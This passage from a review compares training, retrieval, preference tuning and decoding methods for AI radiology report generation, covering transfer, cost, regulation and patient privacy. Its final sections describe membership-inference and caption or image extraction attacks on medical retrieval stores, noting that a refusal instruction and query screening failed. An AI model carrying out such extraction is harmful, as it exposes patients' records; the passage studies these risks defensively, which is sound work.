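| LLaVA-Med with CCD | RadGraph-F1 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.5 |

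On IU-Xray, the trained models lost about 16 points of five-finding F1, while guided LLaVA-Med lost almost 24. The trained models' RadGraph-F1 stayed the same or rose, so the fall in five-finding F1 may partly reflect a different mix of diseases. On all three datasets, the trained models scored far higher than guided LLaVA-Med. CheXpert Plus may not be entirely new to LLaVA-Rad, because the model's image encoder was trained on seven datasets.

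Other tests suggest that the amount and variety of training data matter. *CliQ-RRG* (2026) describes a model that writes reports as questions and answers. Its developers tested it without further training on ReXGradient, which covers 79 medical sites in three US health systems. The version trained on MIMIC-CXR had a CheXbert F1 of 0.581, compared with 0.502 for the version trained on IU-Xray. The paper attributes the difference to larger and more diverse training data, but size is the more likely reason, because MIMIC-CXR has about 50 times as many images as IU-Xray and comes from a single hospital.

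Results were less encouraging in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025), which tested three public models on 1,300 cases from data providers in eight US states. The main weakness was the impression section, where the models lost 13 to 18 points. Every case had at least one confirmed abnormality, so the test is a poor measure of how often the models invent findings in healthy patients.

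Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning makes models copy the phrasing of their training reports, so they perform worse at other institutions. They trained UniRG-CXR with reinforcement learning on more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. In February 2026 it led the public leaderboard ReXrank on four datasets. On ReXGradient and IU-Xray, its main score, 1/RadCliQ, was more than 50% above the previous best. RadCliQ is lower for better reports, and UniRG-CXR's was more than a third below that of the previous best model.

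UniRG-CXR had trained on other cases from all four leaderboard datasets, so its leaderboard result doesn't test it on new hospitals. Its reward was also designed to match RadCliQ. In a more relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a version without IU-Xray or a private dataset, then tested it on both, and it still beat the earlier models. This is good evidence that a trained model can keep its lead on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show whether the number of hospitals or the reinforcement learning was responsible.

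### Does classifier guidance help at other hospitals?

Zhang and colleagues used the same CCD settings for every model and dataset, so their results are a useful test of the claim that training-free methods transfer well. The table shows CCD's gains over greedy decoding, in points.

| Model | IU-Xray: RadGraph-F1 | IU-Xray: five-finding F1 | CheXpert Plus: RadGraph-F1 | CheXpert Plus: five-finding F1 |
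|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.2 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Libra | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

CCD did not lower either score for any model, but the gains varied greatly. The same model could gain a lot on one dataset and almost nothing on the other. Zhang and colleagues report a 397% improvement for MAIRA-2 on the five findings in IU-Xray, but this raised its F1 from only 4.0 to 20.0, still less than half the score of LLaVA-Rad or Libra without guidance.

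CCD raised LLaVA-Rad's RadGraph-F1 on IU-Xray by 9.3 points but barely changed its CheXbert F1, so the gain is hard to attribute to better detection of disease. CCD may instead have altered how the model describes normal anatomy, which RadGraph counts and CheXbert mostly ignores. Some other scores fell, including LLaVA-Med's agreement on words describing change over time, which dropped from 60.2 to 49.0 on IU-Xray.

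The CheXpert Plus results are much less certain than the IU-Xray results, because they come from 72 cases rather than 3,307. It is also unclear whether the classifier was trained on MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. This determines which tests are out-of-distribution for the classifier, because CheXpert Plus uses the CheXpert images and adds reports to them.

| Test set | If the classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR | If the classifier trained on CheXpert |
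|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Familiar hospital | New hospital |
| IU-Xray | New source | New source |
| CheXpert Plus | New hospital | Familiar hospital |

IU-Xray is the safest test of transfer because it is new to the classifier in both cases. If the experiments used the CheXpert version, as the released code does, MAIRA-2's gains were smallest on images from the hospital that supplied the classifier's training data. That would be surprising, but with images from only 72 patients, it could be due to chance.

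These results also don't show that CCD transfers better than other training-free methods, because Zhang and colleagues tested the others only on MIMIC-CXR. They used only frontal chest X-rays. They acknowledge that hospitals also produce lower-quality images, such as portable X-rays, and leave testing on those to future work.

### Does retrieval work across hospitals?

Retrieval should adapt easily to a new hospital, since staff can add local cases to the retrieval database without retraining the model. There is little direct evidence on how well this works.

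In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a retrieval system called RG-MVR on MIMIC-CXR, then tested it on patients from other hospitals without adapting it to those datasets. The system gives less weight to retrieved text that the image does not seem to support.

| Test set | Cases | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|
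| MIMIC-CXR | 3,858 | 0.483 |
| IU-Xray | 4,168 | 0.202 |
| A hospital in China | 22 | 0.071 |

Retrieval is probably not the only reason for the drop. The score of PromptMRG, an earlier system that adds predicted diagnoses to the prompt, fell by a similar amount, from 0.476 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.211 on IU-Xray.

At the Chinese hospital, the baseline model had an F1 of 0.099, and a version of RG-MVR without retrieval had 0.049. With 22 patients, these differences are too small to show whether retrieval helped. Two physicians also checked the reports and found invented comparisons with earlier scans in 9 cases with RG-MVR and 20 with the baseline. They found unsupported statements about medical devices in 7 cases with RG-MVR and 15 with the baseline. RG-MVR therefore seems to have invented less than the baseline, even though its F1 was lower.

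RG-MVR's components beyond retrieval seem important for controlling false findings. On MIMIC-CXR, adding only the retrieval component raised recall from 0.490 to 0.547, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. The full system had a hallucination rate of 39.1% and a recall of 0.518.

*AR-RRG* (2026) reports better transfer for another retrieval system trained only on MIMIC-CXR. Its BLEU-4 on IU-Xray was 0.201, compared with 0.165 for R2Gen, which was trained on that dataset. This is a good result for an unfamiliar dataset, but BLEU-4 measures word overlap, so it cannot show whether the system copied findings from other patients.

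A more direct test would keep the model fixed and replace its store with one from another hospital. Chen and colleagues ran MMed-RAG with a new store and got mixed results, but they also changed the retriever and the underlying model. In tests by Idoko and colleagues, mismatched reports cut CheXbert F1 to about a fifth of its level without retrieval. Their store came from the same hospital as the patients, so a local store does not guarantee suitable matches.

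### Does preference tuning help on unseen datasets?

Preference tuning has shown most of its large gains in tests on the datasets that supplied the training pairs, and its results are weaker on other data. When Kim, Lee and colleagues tuned models on general medical instructions, most of the nine preference methods they compared made LLaVA-Med's chest X-ray reports worse.

*HSCR* (2025) describes a similar failure with pathology images. The preference pairs came from PMC-15M, a collection of figures and captions from medical articles. In each pair, the original caption was the preferred output and a less accurate version was the rejected one. The tuned model's results on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, were unsatisfactory, and making the rejected captions better or worse had no clear effect on them.

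The change of dataset may not have caused this failure. *HSCR* suggests that the rejected captions, written by GPT-4o, were so unlike the medical model's own writing that the model learned little from avoiding them. The paper also uses the failure to argue for its own way of building pairs. A cleaner test would tune one model on pairs from a single hospital, then compare its gains there and at another hospital.

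Preference tuning can at least work on different base models. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found their method ranked first on both HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one. The largest gains were on open-ended questions and reports. This suggests the method does not depend on one model's medical knowledge, though each new model still needs its own tuning.

### What happens with a new type of image?

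Chang and colleagues argue that specialised training transfers poorly, using the example of CheXagent, a model trained only on chest X-rays. It answered 73.9% of chest X-ray questions correctly, but 52.9% of questions about a mixture of X-rays, CT and MRI.

| Model | Training | Chest X-ray questions | Mixed-image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | Chest X-rays | 73.9% | 52.9% |
| LLM-CXR | Chest X-rays | 67.5% | 46.1% |
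| LLaVA-Med | Many kinds of medical image | 69.8% | 49.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | Many kinds of medical image | 68.4% | 49.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | General images | 53.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | General images | 79.4% | 74.1% |

Narrow training may not explain CheXagent's 21-point drop, because the two LLaVA-Med models, which were trained on a wider range of medical images, dropped by 18 to 20 points. CheXagent also had the second-best mixed-image score in the test, behind GPT-4o. The mixed questions may be harder for small models.

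The training-free methods also helped less on mixed images than on chest X-rays. On LLaVA-Med-1.5, OPERA raised accuracy by 5.8 points on chest X-rays and 1.5 points on mixed images, while PAI raised it by 4.7 and 1.5 points.

Mahdavi and colleagues compared methods on chest X-rays, eye images and pathology slides, all with LLaVA-Med-1.5. The table shows each method's change in accuracy relative to greedy decoding, in percentage points. Quilt-1M and PMC-OA are the pathology datasets.

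| Method | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR | Eye images | Quilt-1M | PMC-OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | +1.1 | +3.0 | −5.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| OPERA | −6.3 | −9.0 | −11.1 | −4.2 | −3.3 |
| FactMM-RAG (retrieval) | +7.6 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +4.5 | +1.9 |
| RULE (retrieval and preference tuning) | +11.0 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +4.3 | +2.8 |
| Med-VCD | +13.7 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +8.8 | +6.7 |

DoLa improved results on chest X-rays but made them worse everywhere else. Med-VCD, a training-free method from Mahdavi and colleagues, improved accuracy on all five datasets and beat RULE on four of them. This is the strongest evidence that training-free methods transfer well, but it comes from the method's developers, and some of their other results are hard to explain, so it needs an independent test.

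RULE also did well on every dataset, but its developers adapted it with new data for each type of image. A new type of image may also require a different search method. *Cross-Modal Clinical Knowledge Integration for Mammography Report Generation* (2026) found that retrieving similar-looking mammograms raised the average clinical score by only 0.10%, while matching the image to the text of earlier reports raised it by 1.29%. Mammograms that look alike can have very different diagnoses, just as a normal chest X-ray can resemble an abnormal one.

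### What happens when the task changes?

Chang and colleagues tested seven training-free methods on four models: LLaVA-Med, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, a general-purpose model. Besides VCD, DoLa, OPERA, AvisC and PAI, they included M3ID, which strengthens the influence of the image as the text gets longer, and DAMRO, which reduces the influence of image tokens that attract unusually high attention. OPERA needed too much memory to run on either size of LLaVA-NeXT, and AvisC needed too much to run on the larger one.

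The table shows the results for LLaVA-Med-1.5. Lower CHAIR is better, and higher is better in the other two columns.

| Method | Chest X-ray questions, accuracy | Reports, CHAIR | Reports, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| VCD | 67.2% | 21.1% | 14.0% |
| DoLa | 71.4% | 23.9% | 6.3% |
| OPERA | 74.2% | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| AvisC | 66.5% | 19.2% | 11.8% |
| M3ID | 66.7% | 18.2% | 10.7% |
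| DAMRO | 65.4% | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| PAI | 73.1% | 24.1% | 7.8% |

None of the methods improved both question accuracy and CHAIR, the share of false findings in reports. DoLa, OPERA and PAI improved accuracy but raised CHAIR. AvisC, M3ID and DAMRO did the opposite, and VCD made both worse. A hospital that chose a method from its question-answering results could therefore end up with more hallucinations in its reports.

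PAI, which increases the model's attention to the image, is the clearest example of a method whose gains don't carry over between tasks. It improved accuracy on both chest X-ray and mixed-image questions for all four models, but in report generation it raised CHAIR, the share of reported findings that are false, for all four. On LLaVA-Med-1.5 it also cut recall from 13.3% to 7.8%, so the reports included fewer true findings. One possible reason for the difference is that a yes-or-no answer takes only a few tokens, while errors caused by the altered attention can build up over a long report.

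The choice of score can also reverse the result. Among the methods compared on LLaVA-Med-1.5, PAI's reports ranked first on CheXbert similarity and RadGraph-F1 but last on CHAIR and RaTEScore. Reporting only the first two scores would make PAI look like the best method for reports.

Results also changed with the model. Chang and colleagues call DAMRO promising because it reduced CHAIR and raised recall on both LLaVA-Med models. However, it lowered both scores on the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model and raised both on the larger one. Of the 25 combinations of method and model in the report test, only four reduced CHAIR and raised recall.

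All seven methods lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy on 2,000 questions that combined an X-ray with clinical notes, from 71.8% to between 69.0% and 71.6%. But DoLa, OPERA and PAI raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy by about two points. Most of these methods try to correct how a model uses the image, so there is little reason to expect them to improve its reasoning about a patient's history.

Specialised training can fail even worse on a new task. XrayGPT, a model trained to summarise chest X-rays, did fairly well in the report test, with a CHAIR of 12.8% and recall of 30.9%. On open questions about medical knowledge, it scored 4.78 out of 5 for hallucination, where 5 is worst, compared with 1.76 for LLaVA-Med-1.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4o. It often wrote irrelevant text in the style of a report instead of answering the question. Chang and colleagues left it out of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests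 because it could not follow the instructions well enough.

General models also did better on the questions about patient history, where GPT-4o and the larger LLaVA-NeXT both scored above 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning may weaken a model's reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not compare each medical model with the general model it was built from, so the difference could have other causes.

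### Do training-free methods transfer best?

Training-free methods are the easiest to apply to a new hospital, task or benchmark, but the evidence does not show that their benefits transfer best. They can need retuning for each model and task. OPERA's default settings made LLaVA-Med-1.5 write nonsense in the report test, so Chang and colleagues lowered one setting from 50 to 25 and raised another from 15 to 25. The team did not search for the best settings for any method, so careful tuning might improve the methods' results.

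Kolli and colleagues tested different strengths of VGS-Decoding, which favours words that become less likely when noise hides the image. On VQA-RAD, the best strength was 1.5 for LLaVA-Med and 2.0 for MedGemma. The default strength of 1.0 scored 1.0 point lower for LLaVA-Med and 1.4 points lower for MedGemma. Every strength they tried beat greedy decoding, which suggests VGS-Decoding is less sensitive to its settings than OPERA.

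Changing the underlying model can matter more than changing the method's strength. In Kolli and colleagues' tests, OPERA lowered LLaVA-Med's score by 4.6 points on VQA-RAD and 5.3 on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, but raised MedGemma's by 2.0 and 2.2 points.

Two teams report opposite results for OPERA on LLaVA-Med-1.5, using questions about images from IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR. Chang and colleagues found that OPERA raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Mahdavi and colleagues list scores for the two collections in which it lowered accuracy by 4.9 and 6.5 points compared with the unmodified model. The questions and settings differed, so a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another.

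A hospital would therefore need labelled local cases to check a training-free method before using it. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 1,250 questions for each version, or usually fewer if both versions answered the same questions. The hospital could also use labelled cases to fine-tune a model or build a retrieval store, so a training-free method has the greatest advantage when its default settings already work.

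## What does each route cost to build and run?

Computing is cheap for a single hospital, whichever route it takes. Published training runs for comparable models took about 8 to 240 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Some training-free methods would use more than that to write 100,000 reports. Radiologists' time costs far more than computing, and even training-free methods need radiologists to test them.

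### What does training cost?

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues trained LLaVA-Rad on eight A100 GPUs. The image encoder took 8 hours, the projection layer 4 hours and the final stage 16 hours, for a total of 224 GPU-hours. A hospital that adapted the finished model to its own reports could skip the first two stages and would need at most 128 GPU-hours for a dataset of the same size.

Preference tuning is usually faster because it starts from a finished model and uses fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues trained MMedPO in 2 to 3 hours on four RTX A6000 GPUs, using 1,600 to 9,838 preference pairs per dataset.

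Two 2026 projects fall in the same range. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that checks chest X-ray reports. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026) trained models to write reports from 3D CT scans, which contain far more data than X-rays.

| Training run | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
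| LLaVA-Rad, all three stages | Eight A100s | 224 |
| MMedPO | Four RTX A6000s | 8–12 |
| Report checker, one reinforcement learning run | Three A6000s | 12.7–16.9 |
| 3D CT report model, longest run | H100s | About 240 |

These GPUs differ in speed, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running an L40S GPU at about $0.71 per hour, by spreading its $8,000 price over 12,000 hours of use and adding electricity. At that rate, training LLaVA-Rad would cost about $160. A100s are more expensive, but even at five times the rate the total would be under $800. The rate excludes the rest of the server, cooling and staff.

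Development costs more than a single successful run, because developers also pay for pilots, failed settings and tests. The report-checking study used about 280 A6000 GPU-hours, 17 to 22 times as many as one run, plus about 37 hours on other GPUs. A hospital that needed 20 times LLaVA-Rad's 224 hours would pay about $3,200 at the L40S rate.

Staffing is a stronger reason than computing to consider retraining expensive. A small clinic may have nobody who can prepare the data, run the training and notice when it has gone wrong.

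### What does it cost to prepare the data?

Language models have made labels cheap. Mansuri and colleagues used GPT-4o to label brain bleeds in head CT reports, at $0.0024 per report or $4.88 for 2,000. They then fine-tuned an open model for $1.17, and it matched GPT-4o's accuracy on this narrow, text-only task.

Cleaning a report costs more than labelling it because the model has to write out the whole report. GPT-4o's 2026 price was $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Cleaning a report with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token output would cost $0.0045. At that price, the 237,073 GPT-4 texts used for LLaVA-Rad would cost about $1,070, several times the estimated cost of the training run.

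Expert labels take much longer. For *CLEAR* (2025), GPT-4o labelled chest X-ray reports, and a radiologist re-read the reports where its labels differed from the original ones. Producing 550 labelled reports, with 13 labels each, took about a month, even though the radiologist read only the text. At that pace, 2,000 reports would take more than three and a half months.

Cheap labels also pass on the labelling model's mistakes. In the study by Mansuri and colleagues, GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.48 on chronic bleeds, and the model trained on its labels scored 0.46. The test included just six reports of chronic bleeds, so both scores are imprecise. The study's estimate of about $6 to build the system leaves out the cost of having radiologists label 200 reports for validation and testing.

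Preparing the data for MMedPO may have taken more computing than training. At least three medical language models rate each rejected answer in up to five rounds, so one pair could need 15 ratings. The SLAKE dataset has 4,919 text pairs, which could mean almost 74,000 ratings. One of the rating models has 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the model being tuned. Zhu and colleagues give no time or price for this work.

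### What does retrieval add?

Retrieval needs an index of past cases instead of a training run. Idoko and colleagues indexed 500 studies in under ten minutes on a laptop GPU, or at most 1.2 seconds per study. At that speed, indexing 100,000 studies would take up to 33 hours, and a server GPU would probably be faster. Adding a case later would take about a second.

Storage adds little to the cost. If an embedding has 512 numbers of 4 bytes each, 100,000 embeddings take up about 205 MB. Each report adds a few kilobytes. A system that also gives the model the retrieved images needs much more space, but a hospital already stores its X-rays.

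Retrieval also makes the prompt longer. Three reports of 150 tokens each would add 450 tokens. The added delay should be fairly small because a model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. At GPT-4o's price, the extra tokens would cost about $113 for 100,000 generated reports.

Idoko and colleagues generated 300 reports in 20 to 40 minutes, or 4 to 8 seconds per report, on one T4, an older and fairly slow GPU. A third of the reports did not use retrieval, and the researchers did not time them separately, so the figure does not show how much retrieval slowed the model.

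### How much do decoding methods slow the model?

Decoding methods make every report take longer to generate. Zhang and colleagues found that CCD, their classifier-guided method, took about 1.45 times as long as greedy decoding on two RTX 3090 GPUs. CCD computes two sets of scores for each token, but the time less than doubled, possibly because a GPU can process both prompts together.

Mahdavi and colleagues timed other methods on LLaVA-Med, using chest X-ray questions and one A100 GPU. Ordinary decoding took 494 seconds for the whole test, and OPERA took 2,643.

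The table's last column applies these ratios to 100,000 reports, assuming each takes 6 seconds with ordinary decoding, the middle of the range on the T4. CCD's 45% overhead adds 2.7 seconds per report, or 75 GPU-hours in total.

| Method | Time relative to ordinary decoding | Peak GPU memory | Extra GPU-hours for 100,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.00 | 15.7 GB | 0 |
| CCD | 1.45 | Not given | 75 |
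| VCD | 1.83 | 16.8 GB | 138 |
| Med-VCD | 1.89 | 17.0 GB | 149 |
| DoLa | 1.97 | 16.8 GB | 162 |
| PAI | 4.00 | 19.3 GB | 499 |
| OPERA | 5.35 | 21.9 GB | 725 |

Mahdavi and colleagues say Med-VCD works "without the time overhead of secondary decoding", but it took slightly longer than VCD. Med-VCD's contrastive step slowed LLaVA-Med by only about 14% in their ablation, so most of the delay must have another cause. They combined Med-VCD with beam search, which may explain much of the delay.

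The ratios may not carry over exactly to reports, because the questions in this test need shorter answers. CCD's ratio was also measured on different hardware.

### Which costs dominate?

For a hospital that writes 100,000 reports a year, ordinary decoding at 6 seconds per report takes about 167 GPU-hours, and CCD adds 75. Training took 12 GPU-hours for MMedPO and 224 for LLaVA-Rad. CCD's extra time would equal MMedPO's training time after 16,000 reports and LLaVA-Rad's after about 300,000. OPERA would pass LLaVA-Rad's training time after about 31,000 reports.

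These comparisons treat an hour on any GPU as equal, although an A100 is much faster than a T4. They also leave out data preparation and repeated runs. Even so, they show that "training-free" does not always mean less computing, because a decoding method adds computation for every report, while training adds it once.

At $0.71 per GPU-hour, CCD's 75 hours cost about $53 and OPERA's 725 hours cost about $510. If the hospital already owns a GPU that is often idle, CCD's 75 hours add only about $3 of electricity. None of these sums is large. A slow method is more likely to cause trouble in an emergency, when a doctor is waiting, because a report that normally takes 6 seconds would take 32 seconds with OPERA.

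Radiologists' time costs far more than running the models. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for errors in 1,000 human-written radiology reports. The best version cost $5.58 to run and flagged 88 reports. At an assumed $3 per report, having radiologists check the flagged reports cost $264, about 98% of the total. Only 14 of the 88 contained a real error, so most of the checking cost went on false alarms.

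If radiologists checked all 100,000 drafts at the same price, the hospital would pay $300,000. This is probably an underestimate, since they would also need to look at the X-rays. A method that shortened checking by 1% would save $3,000, more than 50 times the cost of CCD's extra computing. The cheapest route is therefore probably the one that leaves radiologists the fewest errors to find and correct. To identify it, researchers would need to time radiologists as they corrected drafts from each route.

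### Which methods need access to the model's internals?

Commercial services rarely provide the full logits that CCD and VCD need. They usually return only the text, or at most the scores of the few most likely tokens. OPERA, PAI and Med-VCD also use the model's attention weights, which these services do not normally provide.

| Route | Access needed | Works with a typical commercial service? |
|---|---|---|
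| Retraining | Model weights, or a fine-tuning service | Only if the company offers fine-tuning |
| Preference tuning | Model weights, or a preference-tuning service | Only if the company offers preference tuning |
| Retrieval | The prompt | Yes |
| CCD and VCD | Logits for the whole vocabulary | No |
| OPERA, PAI and Med-VCD | Logits and attention weights | No |
| Classifier's findings listed in the prompt | The prompt | Yes |

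To use the decoding methods, a hospital has to run an open-weight model, one whose weights it can download. The hardware is affordable. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues say LLaVA-Rad can run on a single V100, and every method that Mahdavi and colleagues measured would fit on a 24 GB GPU, although OPERA would nearly fill it. The hospital also needs someone to maintain the software. Some fast attention programs never store the full attention weights, so a method that reads those weights may lose the speed-up.

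Running a model locally simplifies upkeep in one way, because the model stays the same until the hospital changes it. Mansuri and colleagues point out that companies can alter a commercial model between releases and withdraw old versions within months. The hospital then has to test the system again after each change.

### What has to be tested again after a change?

Any change that alters the reports can introduce new errors, whether or not it alters the model's weights. To test for these errors, if two radiologists each checked the 290 reports per method estimated earlier, at $3 per report, it would cost $1,740 per method, more than 30 times the cost of CCD's extra computing in the example.

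Companies that sell these systems as medical devices must also follow device rules. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) current guidance on planned changes is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An authorised plan lets a manufacturer update AI software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan should list the intended changes, describe the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

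The guidance applies to the device's AI software as a whole, so a new decoding rule probably needs the same kind of assessment as new weights. A plan might set conditions like these:

| Change | Possible conditions in the plan |
|---|---|
| Retrained or preference-tuned model | Limits on the sources of new data, and minimum scores on a fixed test set |
| Updated retrieval store | Rules for adding cases, a minimum share of normal cases, and tests with mismatched reports |
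| New decoding rule or settings | A permitted range for each setting, and separate limits on false findings and omissions |

The retrieval store is the hardest to manage because staff may add cases every day. Idoko and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat the store as clinical infrastructure because its balance of normal and abnormal cases affects what the model writes about patients. A manufacturer could freeze the store between scheduled tests, but the system would then adapt more slowly to new cases.

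A change outside the plan does not always require a new application. The manufacturer first assesses it under the ordinary rules, according to a guide from the vendor IntuitionLabs. These plans are a regulatory mechanism and do not prove savings in time or money, according to the same guide.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation can require a manufacturer to get approval from a notified body, an organisation that certifies devices, for a change that might affect safety or performance. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change doesn't count as one if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. Neither law exempts a change just because the model's weights stay the same.

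## Which patient data does each route expose?

Retraining, preference tuning and retrieval all use existing patients' records for a new purpose, which training-free decoding avoids. This gives training-free methods a privacy advantage, but a smaller one than their advocates suggest. They still rely on models trained on data from patients elsewhere, and sending a prompt to an outside company exposes the patient's data whichever method the hospital uses.

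### One report on four routes

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest X-ray reports and wants a model to draft new ones. One of the old reports describes a 44-year-old woman who had her left lung removed after tuberculosis.

| Route | What happens to her report | Who may receive it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model trains on it, perhaps after another model has cleaned it | Any outside cleaning service | Phrases from the report, or the fact that it was in the training set |
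| Preference tuning | It becomes one half of a pair, next to a worse version | Any outside model that writes or judges the pairs | The same |
| Retrieval | It stays in a store that the system searches for every new X-ray | Whoever runs the model, each time the search selects her report | The report itself |
| Training-free decoding | Nothing | Nobody new | Nothing from this report |

If she returns for another scan, the model receives her new X-ray on every route.

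### What can leak from a trained model?

A model memorises a record when training on that record changes how it later responds to it. Attackers can exploit this in two main ways. In extraction, they get the model to reproduce text from its training set. In membership inference, they work out whether a record they already have was in the training set, usually from the model's slightly higher confidence on records it was trained on.

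Some of the clearest evidence on extracting patient data comes from text models. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left names and dates in the records to see how many the model would repeat. In 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature, so not every name belonged to a patient.

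The model reproduced text from a patient's record more often when it was given more of that record. With 50 tokens as input, it reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens in 2.3% of cases. With 500 tokens, it did so in 28.2% of cases, but the rate was 7.2% even before fine-tuning, so some of the matches were probably stock phrases. Someone who can supply 500 tokens of a patient's record also already knows a lot about that patient.

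Stopping training early would not fully solve the problem. In a similar model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, before accuracy on new patients peaked at the seventh.

Radiology reports are shorter and more repetitive than inpatient records, so a model that writes "no pleural effusion" reveals nothing about any one patient. A rare finding, such as a woman's missing lung, is a greater concern. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common text.

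Membership inference has also been tested on R2GenCMN, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. In *M^4I* (2022), the attack was right about 82% of the time when the attacker knew the model's design and had similar data. That accuracy is less useful to an attacker when few of the people checked are in the training set. If 100 of 10,000 people are in the training set and the attack is right 82% of the time for both groups, it would flag 82 members and 1,782 non-members, so fewer than one in twenty of the flagged people would be in the training set.

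Attacks on larger models have had mixed results. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on LLaVA, the general model on which LLaVA-Med is based. The attack's AUC was 0.567 for a single image and its text (0.5 is chance) and above 0.8 for sets of five. Patients who have regular X-rays may therefore be easier to identify than those with only one, although this test did not use medical images. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), membership inference on a model of electronic health records was not statistically significantly better than chance.

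Such averages can hide a serious risk to a few patients. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 classifiers on random halves of each of several medical datasets, then measured how well an attack worked on each patient. Even when the attack performed close to chance overall, it was almost always right for a small group of patients.

The risk grew with model size. On a set of skin images, no patient had an attack AUC of at least 0.95 with the smallest model tested, but one in ten did with a much larger model. Attacks on CheXpert X-ray models were generally less successful. In emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

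The harm depends on whose X-rays are in the training set. If the hospital trains on all its chest X-rays, a successful attack reveals only that the woman had an X-ray there. If it trains only on patients from its tuberculosis clinic, the attack also reveals that she was a patient at that clinic.

### Does preference tuning add to the risk?

Preference tuning carries the same risks as other training, and its data can include more than reports. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) lists prompts, responses, preference labels and context from users. A hospital that builds preference pairs from radiologists' corrections would also keep a record of how each radiologist works.

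*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues that DPO models are more vulnerable to membership inference than models trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, because DPO overfits its training pairs more. The paper concerns text models, so it is weak evidence about leakage from medical vision-language models. Preference tuning usually needs fewer examples than retraining on a whole archive, so it may expose fewer patients.

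### What can leak from a retrieval store?

Retrieval exposes patient data more directly, because the model receives the text of old reports and need not have memorised it. In Idoko and colleagues' system, each entry held a study number, the location of the image, the report and its disease labels. Removing names from such a store does not remove details such as a missing lung. Those details can reach another patient's report without any attack, as happened in that study when mentions of a goiter and a missing breast were copied.

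In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) tested deliberate attacks on a store of about 2,500 medical images and captions from the ROCOv2 dataset. The attacker had a copy of an image and could only send queries to the system. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Attack | Range across three models |
|---|---|
| Stored images correctly identified as stored | 81–91% |
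| "Stored" answers that were correct | 99–100% |
| Exact caption recovered, five results in the prompt | 38–45% |
| Exact caption recovered, 20 results in the prompt | 34–70% |
| Exact caption recovered, no reranking | 54–78% |

Reranking reorders the search results by how well each caption fits the image. It reduced leaks mainly because it often left the target image out of the prompt. A larger store also leaked fewer exact captions, since it held more images similar to the target that the search could retrieve instead.

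An attacker may not need a patient's image to extract data from a retrieval store. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sent 500 queries to a store of 79,789 ROCOv2 images and captions. The queries retrieved 101 different images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced close copies of 46 to 81 of them, depending on the measure of similarity. A model that outputs only text can describe a retrieved image but cannot copy it this way.

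ROCOv2 consists of images from published articles, so neither experiment exposed private records, but both show that models readily repeat what a search returns. In a hospital, mostly staff can query the system, and someone who has the woman's X-ray may be able to open her record anyway. The danger is greater if several hospitals share a store or if patients can query it.

Telling the model to refuse is a poor defence. Al-Lawati and Wang added such an instruction, and none of the three models followed it. When five other language models screened the queries, none flagged the membership question as an attack, and only two clearly flagged the caption request.

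Retrieval has one privacy advantage over training. If a patient asks the hospital to stop using their report, staff can delete it from the retrieval store, and later prompts will not contain it. Removing the report's influence from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining.

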